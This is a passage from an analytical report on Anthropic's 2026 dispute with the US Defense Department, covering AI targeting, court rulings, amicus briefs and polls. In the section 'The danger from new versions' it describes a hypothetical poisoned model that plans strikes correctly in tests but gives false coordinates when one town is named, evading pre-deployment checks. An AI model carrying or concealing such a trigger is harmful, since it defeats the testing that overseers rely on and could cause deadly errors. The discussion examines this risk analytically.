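Software makers can still help by building checks into their products. Lewis said that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them". A targeting program could show the date of the latest image beside every proposed target and block any file older than a set limit. By November, Palantir was promoting its products with a new focus on civilian protection, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). However, warnings work only if officers act on them, and CNN's sources said that officers had ignored the alerts in the case of Minab.

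### When autonomy might do better

The simplest argument for removing the human decision is speed. According to The Washington Institute, Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force Special Operations Command, said that AI had cut the time needed to get warnings to aircrews in the Iran war from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Those warnings did not fire any weapons, but they show why delay is dangerous, since a missile launched at an aircraft would arrive long before a warning that took 20 minutes. Requiring a person to approve each shot carries the same danger, as in Michael's example of a missile 90 seconds away.

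Human approval may also make targeting less accurate. Suppose a machine proposes 1,000 attacks and is right about 980 of them. A tired officer rejects ten of the 20 wrong ones, but also 98 of the right ones, which raises the number of errors from 20 to 108. That count is a fair measure for a ship under fire, because any of the 98 missiles he failed to stop could sink it. With a drone over a town, he can look again at the 98 targets, and the ten wrongful attacks he prevented might have killed families, so counting all errors equally is misleading.

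Jamming is harder to solve with better procedures. If an enemy cuts the radio link, a drone that needs approval can return home, circle until the link comes back, or attack a target that a person had already chosen. The last option, a semi-autonomous attack, is often enough, because software can follow a particular tank and steer into it without further contact. Full autonomy is necessary only when the drone must find its target after losing contact, for example when it is looking for launchers that move every hour. This could happen often in a war against a capable enemy. The commander would still decide where and when to send the drone, but nobody could correct its mistakes once the link was lost.

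The reported facts of the Minab strike give little support to the case for autonomous weapons. A weapon that took its target from the same database would have hit the same school, with no officer who might have asked for a newer image. But a program that compared every site on the list with the latest satellite images could have found the playground, and it could have checked 1,000 sites without fatigue. This supports using AI to stop attacks, which does not require giving it the authority to launch them.

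Whether officers or machines make fewer fatal mistakes probably depends on the task, and the experiments with aircraft silhouettes cannot show which would make fewer in a war. Lewis argued that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results of an attack afterwards, whether a person or a machine made the decision. Armed forces could also test their officers beforehand, as airport security services test whether staff are paying attention by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. A military could add schools and hospitals to the target lists used in exercises, then count how many its officers catch when working at different speeds, with and without independent images.

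## Whether a supplier's refusal makes it a security risk

Anthropic lost its place in the Defense Department's systems over its two bans, even though they did not restrict the targeting work in Iran. The Department formally declared Anthropic's products a danger to national security under two laws, when it could have ended the relationship and bought from someone else. Each law has its own route to court, so Anthropic sued twice. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on nearly every claim. On 25 September, a panel of the D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled against it, 2–1.

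### Two definitions of a supply chain risk

Congress passed Section 3252 in 2010 because it worried that the globalization of the technology industry had left military networks open to attack. The Senate committee behind the law feared that suppliers would slip counterfeit or malicious code into critical systems. In its 2012 instructions, the Department described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". A typical case would be a router containing hidden code that lets a foreign spy service read the traffic.

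The Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 has much of the same wording, with a few changes that turned out to matter. Agencies had rarely used it before this case, according to Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog.

| | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
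| What they might do it to | National security systems | Covered information technology products |
| Effect on the technology | Spying on, denying, disrupting or otherwise *degrading* its use | Spying on, denying, disrupting or otherwise *manipulating* its use |
| Warning to the supplier | None required by the statute, though the Constitution may require it | Required beforehand, unless national security makes the matter urgent |
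| Court that reviews it | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit |

"Any person" can include a friendly American company, whereas "an adversary" suggests an enemy. "Manipulate" also has an innocent meaning that "subvert" lacks, as when a pilot manipulates an aircraft's controls. According to Bot Mutiny, the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in Section 3252. The rulings are therefore consistent on what the two statutes mean, but they conflict over why the government acted and whether it treated Anthropic fairly.

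### Michael's risk memo

The Department's case rested almost entirely on the four-page memo that Emil Michael wrote on 2 March. He argued that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation". He said Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought the Department had crossed a red line. Claude might also "drift", meaning that it could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. The Department, he wrote, would be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain hidden biases or backdoors (secret ways into a system).

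By Michael's account, Anthropic became an unacceptable supplier gradually, as the risk in a "potentially manageable" business negotiation kept rising. The risk rose when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when the company, as he saw it, asked for a role in approving operations. He said Anthropic then became "increasingly hostile" in the press, and its leadership finally questioned the use of Claude in an operation, apparently the Venezuela raid.

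All of these steps concern how Anthropic behaved as a negotiator. Michael did not cite a flaw in Claude or an attempt to tamper with it. A supplier's attitude can still matter to security. For example, a prudent commander would change the locks on an armoury if the locksmith who held the keys began quarrelling with the army about how it used its weapons. But the comparison applies only if Anthropic still had comparable access.

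Michael also argued that Anthropic's "unreasonably restrictive terms" gave it an "operational veto", and that this alone met the definition of a supply chain risk in Section 3252. On that view, a contract clause that the Department disliked was itself such a risk.

### What Anthropic can do to a deployed model

Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public sector work explained the technology to the California court in written declarations, and the government offered no evidence to contradict what they said. A language model is essentially a huge file of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets during training. Once the Department or a contractor has installed Claude on a military system, the weights stay the same, so the model cannot drift by itself. Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the installed model or shut it down.

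To change Claude after delivery, Anthropic must train a new model to replace the old one, whereas makers of ordinary software often make small corrections to the delivered product. The Department must approve the new model before anyone can use it for operations.

Before the Department gives that approval, it and the cloud companies hosting the model test the model's security and behaviour. They give it prompts that resemble the intended work, then compare its answers with baseline results and people's answers. Anthropic does not carry out or supervise these tests, though it responds to the Department's feedback.

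On 17 March, Michael told the court it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. The government dropped this claim, its most alarming, within weeks. In his next declaration, a week later, Michael discussed only the danger from new versions, and the Department's lawyers later wrote that access to a deployed model was not its "true concern". Lin concluded that the risk assessment was based on a "core misunderstanding" of the technology, which Anthropic could easily have corrected if the Department had asked.

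### The danger from new versions

The D.C. Circuit answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The argument has force, because if the Department kept the Claude of early 2026 to avoid any change by Anthropic, its model would soon be outdated.

Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, described how much a developer decides in training. Anthropic has blocked Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. It also trains Claude on a "constitution", a set of written principles on matters such as avoiding harm and respecting privacy. The majority noted that such restrictions had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks.

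The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention are weak evidence about military use, because they came from the ordinary commercial model. Still, they show that training can stop a model from completing a task even when an officer is willing to break the usage policy in the contract.

Suppose Anthropic trained its next model to refuse to guide armed drones. A tester who asked it to guide one would discover the refusal the same day, so no commander would first learn of it in the middle of a battle. The Department would have a purchasing problem, but it could keep using the old version while it looked for another supplier.

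A secret change would be much harder to find. A model might plan air strikes correctly in 10,000 tests but give false coordinates whenever a prompt mentioned one town. Testers who never typed that town's name would see nothing wrong. The government's lawyers called this kind of sabotage "model poisoning". They gave Lin no evidence that the Department's tests would miss it, and they did not claim that an audit of the Claude models already in use had found any tampering.

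That silence is only modest reassurance, since an audit could miss a well-hidden change. But any developer that trains models for the Department could poison one. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other black-box models, so its remaining argument was that it no longer trusted Anthropic in particular. Yet a company planning secret sabotage would have done better to sign the contract and keep quiet. Anthropic had announced in advance which uses it would not allow, and had offered to help the Department switch to a competitor.

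The majority's point about amber is a good reason to find another supplier, but it does little to explain why the Department needed to act within days. Even if the Department was right to distrust future versions, it decided when to install a new model, so it could have refused every update from Anthropic and replaced Claude at its own pace. American forces went on using Claude for months after the designation.

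### Whether an open refusal is manipulation

Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that Congress had written the 2018 law against hostile states and other bad actors, but the majority disagreed. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from a technology trade association, describes the majority's reading. To "manipulate" a product means "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" it, and to "deny" a function means "to decline to grant or allow" it. Neither definition involves deceit. Under this reading, a developer manipulates its model by training it to behave in a certain way, and denies a function by training it to refuse a task.

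Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that they made no difference, because the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the verbs around "manipulate", such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", gave it a more sinister meaning. Similarly, a football league's ban on "punching, kicking or otherwise touching" an opponent would not be read as covering handshakes. Henderson also looked at the law's history in Congress and concluded that it targeted "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Anthropic had been open about its restrictions, so in her view the law did not cover the company.

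The words "any person" somewhat favour the majority, since they show that Congress did not limit the 2018 law to foreign enemies. But they do not settle whether the person must act deceitfully. Congress may have chosen the wider phrase to cover people such as an American employee who sabotages a computer system over a grudge. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

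A broad definition can have a sensible purpose. Suppose a company openly disables its navigation program in certain countries because its owners are pacifists. An army that has to drive convoys through one of those countries has the same problem as if a foreign spy had disabled the program. The army can avoid this by not buying the program, but that is harder if a contractor has already built it into a larger system.

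The majority's definition covers too many suppliers. Every large AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests. By the dictionary meaning of "deny", OpenAI has more power over the Department's work through its filters than Anthropic had over a deployed Claude model.

Henderson wrote that, on the majority's reading, a contractor willing and able to enforce terms the Department finds unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. Whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk the same label. The Act still requires the secretary to find that an exclusion is necessary for national security and that milder measures are not reasonably available. Those conditions protect suppliers only if judges examine the secretary's reasons, but the majority said that such questions called for "more deference" to the Department.

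### Retaliation or a failed negotiation

The First Amendment forbids the government from punishing a company for its opinions. Both courts agreed that it protects Anthropic's public arguments about AI safety and that the Department's action was serious enough to count as punishment, but they disagreed about what had caused the action.

Lin found direct evidence of retaliation in the officials' words. In his post of 27 February, Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael complained in his memo that the company had chosen to "publicly spat" with the Department. The Department had worked under similar restrictions for two years without calling them a security risk, but it announced the label the day after Dario Amodei publicly refused its terms.

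The judge next asked whether the government would have done the same if Anthropic had refused in private. The government had to prove that it would have, and she held that it had not. Its lawyers had written that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". If that was the real fear, signing the contract would not have removed it, so the refusal to sign could not fully explain the label.

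The D.C. Circuit drew the opposite conclusion from the order of events. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces this part of the opinion. Katsas wrote that Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the Department had still awarded it a large contract in 2025. The Department kept negotiating after Amodei published his essay in January, and acted only after the talks over the "all lawful uses" clause broke down. Katsas thought Hegseth's insults had little bearing on whether the exclusion was lawful, and he read the post as mainly a complaint about the contract.

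Hegseth threatened to apply the designation two days before Amodei's public statement, which supports Katsas's view. Lin pointed out that the dispute was in the newspapers by then. But the threat makes it likely that a quiet refusal would also have ended the contract, and perhaps led to the designation.

The contract does not explain as well why President Trump's order covered agencies that do no military work, or why Hegseth's ban covered suppliers' civilian business. Lin had to judge these actions together, and she saw an attempt to make a public example of a critic. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the Department's decision to exclude Claude from its own supply chain, and that decision was much easier to explain as the end of a failed negotiation.

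Katsas's explanation has another problem. If Anthropic could have avoided the label by signing, Hegseth was using a security finding to win an argument over contract terms. Signing would not make a real saboteur less dangerous. The majority could answer that, under its definition, the refusal was the risk. But by the government's own account, Anthropic would have trained the next version of Claude whether or not it signed.

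### The Mythos talks as evidence

The government's other dealings with Anthropic also made Lin doubt that officials feared sabotage. She noted that Hegseth had treated the company as essential to national security when he threatened to use the Defense Production Act. She also cited Michael's "very close" email and the government's talks with Anthropic about Mythos, the company's model for finding security flaws in software.

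Anthropic briefed senior officials from several agencies on Mythos before releasing it outside the company. It later gave government partners access, and spent its own money helping to secure critical software. According to news reports in the court record, the White House budget office began preparing rules for agencies that wanted to use Mythos, and NASA and the National Security Agency started deploying it. The government gave the court no evidence to explain why it would work on such projects with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

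Officials may have had reasons to seek Anthropic's help. An engineer can confirm a software flaw that Mythos reports before acting on it, while an officer in combat may have no time to check a model's plan. Lin's injunction of 26 March had also suspended the bans, and officials in different agencies may have disagreed about Anthropic. But none of this required anyone to seek the company's help. A model that searches critical software for flaws can reveal where the country is easiest to attack, so it would be strange to accept one from a "hostile party".

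The Mythos talks are therefore strong evidence that much of the government did not expect Anthropic to commit sabotage, but weaker evidence about the Department's other worry, that a future Claude might openly refuse a military task.

### Fair warning and milder measures

Under both laws, the secretary must find in writing that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Hegseth made that statement, but Lin found no sign in the record that anyone had considered such measures. Section 3252 also requires the secretary to explain to Congress which alternatives he considered. Hegseth sent six identical letters to congressional committees, and none contained the explanation.

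The Department had milder options. It could have tested each new version more thoroughly, stopped accepting new versions while it moved to another supplier, or used its ordinary purchasing powers to remove Claude. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Hegseth preferred "a clean break" to the delay and expense of examining every contractor's use of the model. That is a fair concern in a supply chain with many contractors, but taking six months to remove the model weakens the argument for a clean break.

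Lin found another irregularity. The Department's regulations call for the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk before the secretary can use Section 3252, but Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote the assessment instead. He said that reorganisations in 2025 had made his office responsible for assessing AI suppliers, but the Department had not shown that it had changed the regulation. He was also negotiating with Anthropic at the time, trying to make it accept his contract terms.

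The two courts also disagreed about when Anthropic should have had a chance to respond. Citing urgency, Hegseth skipped the advance notice that the 2018 Act normally requires. The Department sent Anthropic its supporting material on 19 March, more than two weeks after the designation. Anthropic replied, and on 3 June Hegseth confirmed his decision. The company then filed a second petition with the D.C. Circuit as a precaution (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*).

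The appeals court held that any mistake in giving notice was harmless, because Anthropic had already argued its case to Hegseth and lost. It also held that the Constitution allowed the Department to act first and hear from the company afterwards, because the Department needed to move quickly.

Lin saw no such need, because the Department controlled when it installed new versions of Claude and had not shown why it could not wait for a reply. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit ruling from 18 August about Hesai, which the Defense Department had labelled a Chinese military company. The appeals court had refused to assume that letting Hesai respond beforehand would have made no difference.

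A hearing is less useful after the person deciding has publicly committed himself. Hegseth ended his post of 27 February with "This decision is final." Had Anthropic been heard a week earlier, it might still not have changed his mind, but it could at least have corrected the claim that it was able to switch Claude off, and Hegseth could have accepted the correction without publicly reversing himself.

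### What each ruling left in force

Lin set aside the Section 3252 designation and Hegseth's wider ban on doing business with Anthropic. The government had conceded that no statute authorised the ban, but Hegseth never withdrew it. She also ruled for Anthropic on the president's order. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reported that the administration could no longer enforce the measures. Lin refused the government's request to delay her injunction for a week.

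Lin ruled against Anthropic on some points. She rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action against the company. She also left the Department free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully and to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit left the designation under the 2018 Act in place. The designation bars contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts. The court had already refused on 8 April to suspend it while the case was pending. In that earlier decision, quoted by MeriTalk, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the danger of judges managing the Department's AI supply during a war.

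Under the two rulings, a civilian agency can use Claude, and an aircraft manufacturer can use it to help design airliners but not in its work on an Air Force contract. This could continue for years unless a court overturns the designation or the Department withdraws it.

### The appeals

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case before either the same three judges or the full court. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the petition, Anthropic argued that the majority had given the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even those that had shown no hostility or bad motive. It also complained that an American company with a long record of government work had received less protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations, which are normally entitled to notice before the government labels them. On free speech, it pointed to the conflict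 with Lin's finding of retaliation.

The full court rehears few cases, but this one has better prospects than most. According to Morse, the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the petition had become public by early December. Agreeing to rehear the case would not in itself lift the designation.

The California case may also continue. The government appealed against Lin's March injunction on 2 April, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. Lin's final judgment in August has since replaced the temporary injunction. It is unclear from public reports whether the government has appealed against that judgment too.

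Any such appeal would go to the Ninth Circuit, which does not have to follow the D.C. Circuit. It could uphold Lin's reading of Section 3252 without contradicting the D.C. Circuit, which accepted that the older law was narrower. If it also upheld her finding of retaliation, the two appeals courts would have given opposite accounts of why the government acted against Anthropic, and the Supreme Court would have a stronger reason to take the case.

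## How commentators judged the two sides

The courts had to decide whether the government broke the law. Commentators also asked whether each side had behaved well, and they often conflated three questions: whether Anthropic was right to want its two bans, whether the Defense Department was right to refuse them, and whether the government was justified in punishing the company.

Microsoft and OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's terms but opposed the supply chain risk designation, which was the penalty for refusing them. Microsoft asked a federal court to block the designation, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). In May it signed its own agreement with the Pentagon for "lawful operational use".

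### The briefs against the punishment

On 22 April 2026, outsiders filed 15 briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket. Those who filed included former service secretaries (the civilian heads of the Army, Navy and Air Force), former judges, Catholic theologians, investors, and Leon Panetta, a defense secretary under President Obama. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed the only brief supporting the government.

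That ratio does not measure expert opinion, because people file such briefs to influence the result or because one side's lawyers have asked them to, and nobody counts the experts who stay out. Supporters of the Department could leave the argument to its lawyers. Defence contractors had a strong reason not to criticise their main customer. Lockheed Martin said it would follow the president's and the Department's direction and look for other suppliers, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). It would probably have done so whatever its executives thought of the label.

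Many of the briefs also made arguments that would hold even if Anthropic were wrong about weapons or surveillance. A group of 149 former judges, appointed by presidents and governors of both parties, wrote that "no one is trying to force the Department to contract with Anthropic", KVIA reported. Their law firm, Gibson Dunn (2026), summarised their argument as being that national security is not an exception to ordinary judicial review. The D.C. Circuit did review the designation, so the disagreement was mostly about how closely judges should examine a defense secretary's reasons in wartime.

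Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House in 2025, joined several other policy writers and think tanks on the Foundation for American Innovation's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). The brief said the Department's power over supply chain risks "deserves serious respect", but argued that Congress had defined those risks in technical terms and set conditions for using the power. Someone who thought both bans were foolish could have signed it. Alan Rozenshtein also filed in support of Anthropic, although he had written in February that reasonable people could disagree about both bans and that Congress should set the rules.

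Former military and national security officials also criticised the punishment. Newsday reported that 22 former high-ranking military officials, including former secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force, asked a court to block the designation. A separate group of former national security officials, including Society for the Rule of Law president Alan Raul, called it a pretext for retaliation, according to the society's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic PBC vs. Department of War* (2026). These former officials know how the government normally treats its suppliers, though they had left office before this dispute.

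In early March, Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, signed a letter to Congress with other former officials, academics and the head of a teachers' union. Gizmodo's *Former Military Officials, Academics, and Tech Policy Leaders Denounce Pentagon's Tactics* quotes their view that such designations exist to stop infiltration by foreign adversaries. Their view describes the typical case well, although the D.C. Circuit later read the 2018 law more broadly.

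Civil liberties groups worried about the precedent. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology filed a joint brief in March (ACLU, 2026). In June, the free speech group FIRE, the digital rights group EFF, the libertarian Cato Institute and others called the Pentagon's conduct a "temper tantrum" in EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026). They feared it would discourage other companies from disagreeing with the government.

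These groups objected to the Department's demand as well as the punishment. They argued that asking Anthropic to remove Claude's constraints meant asking it to give up its freedom of expression. This argument is persuasive if the government threatens a company that refuses. Without a threat, it would also apply to the product changes that large customers constantly request from suppliers, who lose no freedom if they can safely refuse.

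Four technology trade associations made a more commercial argument in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). Since 1994, Congress has told agencies to buy ordinary commercial products where they can, and companies usually sell these products on their standard terms. The associations warned that if a disagreement over terms can lead to a finding that the seller threatens national security, companies will reconsider whether government business is worth the risk. They added that the rules on debarment, the usual way to exclude a contractor, require notice and forbid using it as punishment.

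Unlike typical commercial terms, Anthropic's bans restricted what an army may do, which weakens the argument. The Department could reasonably treat such terms as a reason to buy elsewhere. But the associations' objection to the label still stands, because a buyer can reject a contract without a security finding.

The associations openly stated their interest. Many of their members sell to the Department, and many use Claude to build what they sell, so the ban could force them to pay for redesigning products. Microsoft had interests on both sides, as a major government contractor that had agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Rivals stood to win Anthropic's lost business, but they could imagine receiving the same label after a future disagreement.

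### The case for punishing Anthropic

Those who defended the government mostly argued that an army cannot depend on a supplier that limits what the army may do. In *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, published on the conservative law blog Legal Insurrection, Eastman (2026) wrote that the Pentagon need not rely on a company whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell had made a similar point before the break with Anthropic, saying that wider access would keep the company from "jeopardizing critical military operations", according to DW.

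This is a good reason to stop buying Claude, and the former judges and most other critics accepted that the Department could do so. After the California ruling in August, Cathy Gellis argued in Techdirt's *Pete Hegseth And His Department Of Unconstitutional Revenge Lose Again In California* (2026) that the government did not have to buy Claude but could not punish Anthropic for its views. She also called Hegseth's demands "dangerously unethical", so she sided with Anthropic on the bans too. But her point about punishment would hold even if the demands had been reasonable.

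Defenders of the label have to explain why ending the contract was not enough. The best reason is that contractors had built Claude into their own products, so the Department could stop buying from Anthropic and still depend on its model.

The government's lawyers also denied that the label was as severe as critics claimed. According to TechNet's brief, they argued that it only kept Anthropic's software out of work on the Department's contracts and did not shut the company out of its trade. That fairly describes the formal designation, but not Hegseth's wider ban or the president's order to civilian agencies. Anthropic called the designation "a dangerous precedent for any American company that negotiates with the government", according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026).

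### Whether Anthropic wanted the publicity

In his risk memo, Emil Michael accused Anthropic of "brand-building" and called its public statements "duplicitous". The Washington Examiner opinion article *In the Anthropic-Pentagon battle, the real autonomous weapon was PR* made much the same charge. It agreed that companies should resist unreasonable government requests, but doubted that Anthropic had done so.

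Anthropic gained customers. Claude reached first place in Apple's App Store, and The Washington Times (2026) reported that one-star reviews of ChatGPT jumped by 775% on the Saturday after OpenAI announced its deal. In *Anthropic and US Government Split Is a Marketing Lesson*, Robbins (2026) told defence technology firms that they can win trust by clearly explaining their ethical limits.

But much of that gain came because OpenAI chose to announce its deal the same evening, which Anthropic did not control. Anthropic also estimated that the government's measures could cost it several billion dollars, far more than it stood to gain from app subscriptions. Dario Amodei had explained his limits to Michael in a private email six weeks before he published his refusal. A company looking mainly for attention would not have needed months of private talks or offered to give up most of its other restrictions.

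Both sides used the press. Amodei published his essay on red lines in January, while officials criticised the company through reporters, often anonymously. The Council on Foreign Relations' article contrasts Amodei's offer of a smooth handover with Michael's reply calling him a liar. Amodei's language in his leaked memo to staff was no better.

Anthropic probably welcomed the good publicity when it came. That is weak evidence about whether the bans were sensible, because a company can profit from a good rule as easily as from a bad one.

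### A military supplier with objections

Anthropic was an odd company to lead opposition to the Pentagon. It had partnered with Palantir, sought high security clearances and become the only major developer whose model the military could use on classified systems. Human rights groups thought its limits were far too weak for a company so involved in war. Some of the Pentagon's supporters thought a company that had taken its money had no right to complain.

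One voter told the pollster Change Research that Anthropic had accepted $200 million and could not "say afterwards how this technology is to be used". This gets the order of events wrong, because Anthropic's usage policy applied from the start of the contract and the Department asked to change it later. Another voter compared Anthropic to a fork maker forbidding customers to eat with their right hand. That comparison is better, but a fork maker knows how a fork will behave, and Anthropic objected partly because it could not be sure how Claude would.

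Anthropic never claimed to oppose military work. Amodei wrote on the day he refused the Department's terms that his "strong preference" was to keep serving it with the two safeguards in place. Michigan Public reported that, after the designation, he said he did not want troops to lose important tools during major combat. Helping an army plan strikes while refusing to automate them is consistent, whatever one thinks of the strikes.

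A fairer criticism is that Anthropic helped create the dependence that made its refusal so disruptive. The Department chose to rely on one model, as Michael later admitted, but Anthropic benefited from that choice. Anthropic knew it had limits it would not give up, and could have pressed the Department to find a second supplier before the dispute began.

### Claude's constitution

The current version of Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026, tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

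Abiri, a law professor, objected in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026) that Anthropic's constitution does not govern the models the company supplies to the military, where refusal might matter most. Anthropic had told TIME magazine that those models "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". Abiri called this "an extraordinary admission" and argued that the military versions might have no published rules at all.

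Anthropic disclosed the exception in the constitution itself, which states that it is written for the general versions of Claude and that some specialised models "don't fully fit" it. One ordinary reason for the exception is that a model that refuses to discuss weapons is of little use to an intelligence analyst. "Wouldn't necessarily" and "don't fully fit" are also weaker than Abiri's claim that the constitution does not govern these models, and they leave open the possibility that Claude Gov learned most of the same principles.

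Even so, the exception weakens one of Amodei's main arguments. He feared automated armies because machines, unlike soldiers, would obey any order. Training models to refuse illegitimate orders is one possible answer, but the public cannot tell whether Anthropic trained the models it built for the military this way. Anthropic could publish the principles it uses for those models without revealing anything about operations.

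The D.C. Circuit majority cited Claude's constitution as an example of how Anthropic shapes the model's behaviour. If the military models in dispute were trained differently, the constitution was weaker evidence against the company.

### Whether executives should decide

Abiri gave Anthropic credit for resisting "more forcefully than any major AI company has resisted any government". But he did not think the use of AI to choose bombing targets should depend on the courage of one chief executive. Michael had called the company's limits undemocratic for a similar reason. He wanted the executive branch to decide within existing law, while Abiri wanted the decision made through legislatures, treaties and public debate.

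Abiri also pointed out that Anthropic already had experience consulting the public, having asked about 1,000 Americans in 2023 to propose principles for an AI constitution. Only about half of the resulting constitution overlapped with the company's own version, and a model trained on the public's principles showed less bias and performed equally well. According to Abiri, the 2026 constitution does not mention the experiment.

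Anthropic replied that it was not making military policy. In his statement of 5 March, Amodei wrote that operational decisions belong to the military and that the two bans concerned broad areas of use. This answers the charge that he wanted to run operations, but only partly answers the charge of making policy, because a ban on a whole area of use is a policy, and it affects the public when the company is the only supplier. Once eight other companies had signed agreements, Anthropic's rules had little effect beyond limiting what it would sell.

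Polls in 2026 found widespread distrust of both sides. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a September poll, found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) found in March that 61% had little or no trust in the federal government to use AI surveillance without abusing it. The Atlantic Council's *The Anthropic standoff reveals a larger crisis of trust over AI* (2026) described a "fraying social contract" between AI companies, the government and the public.

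### Opinion polls

On 25 February, the day after Hegseth's ultimatum, Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults online about the dispute for the think tank ITIF. Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) reports that 47% thought penalising Anthropic would be government overreach, while 29% thought it would be necessary for national security. But 56% had heard little or nothing about the dispute, and the government had not yet announced any penalty.

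The split was 50% to 35% among people who knew of the dispute, but ITIF's press release, *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), reported these figures as the view of Americans in general.

Other surveys followed in March, including YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit how US* (2026), Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), and a Data for Progress poll in Demand Progress' *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin's Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026). Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also from March, covered military AI without mentioning Anthropic.

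| Poll | Dates and sample (2026) | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult | 25 February, 1,976 adults | Is penalising Anthropic overreach or necessary for national security? | 47% overreach, 29% necessary |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 6–8 March, 2,200 adults | What should the government do if a company refuses to allow domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons? | 41% negotiate limits, 12% require those uses, 16% ban the company from US business, 31% unsure |
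| Demand Progress | 6–8 March, 1,251 likely voters | Should the government be able to compel unrestricted access for military operations? | 53% no |
| YouGov | 6–9 March, US adults | Should companies be able to restrict military use, or should the military use the tools as it wants? | 44% companies, 25% military |
| Change Research | 8–12 March, 1,541 registered voters | Do you side with Anthropic or with Hegseth? | 47% Anthropic, 31% Hegseth |
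| Quinnipiac University | 19–23 March, 1,397 adults by phone | "Do you support or oppose the military using AI to select military targets?" | 36% support, 51% oppose |
| Robbins | March, 1,000 people | Do you approve of labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk? | 48% approve, 24% disapprove |

Only the survey that Robbins reported found more support than opposition for the punishment. Robbins, who works for a public relations agency, did not publish the survey's exact wording, so the result is hard to compare with the others. People who know little about the case may also approve of a "supply chain risk" label because it sounds like a routine precaution. In the same survey, 61% wanted AI companies to have at least a limited say in decisions about military AI.

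Some poll sponsors on the other side had already taken a position. The Americans for Responsible Innovation press release, *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (Rocco, 2026), acknowledges that the group's president, Brad Carson, had signed the letter to Congress a few days before its poll. The poll's question about a company that refuses did not offer the option of buying from someone else, the remedy that most of the briefs accepted. The question's harshest option, a ban on all business in the United States, went well beyond what the government did.

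Small changes in the wording of poll questions had large effects on the responses. In the Morning Consult poll for ITIF, 65% of Republicans agreed that technology companies have a responsibility to limit how customers use their products, but only 43% thought AI companies should be allowed to ban uses such as domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. When Americans for Responsible Innovation asked about continuously tracking citizens' communications and movements, 24% would allow it and 62% would not. Quinnipiac asked about AI in "surveillance for security purposes" and found 45% in favour and 44% against.

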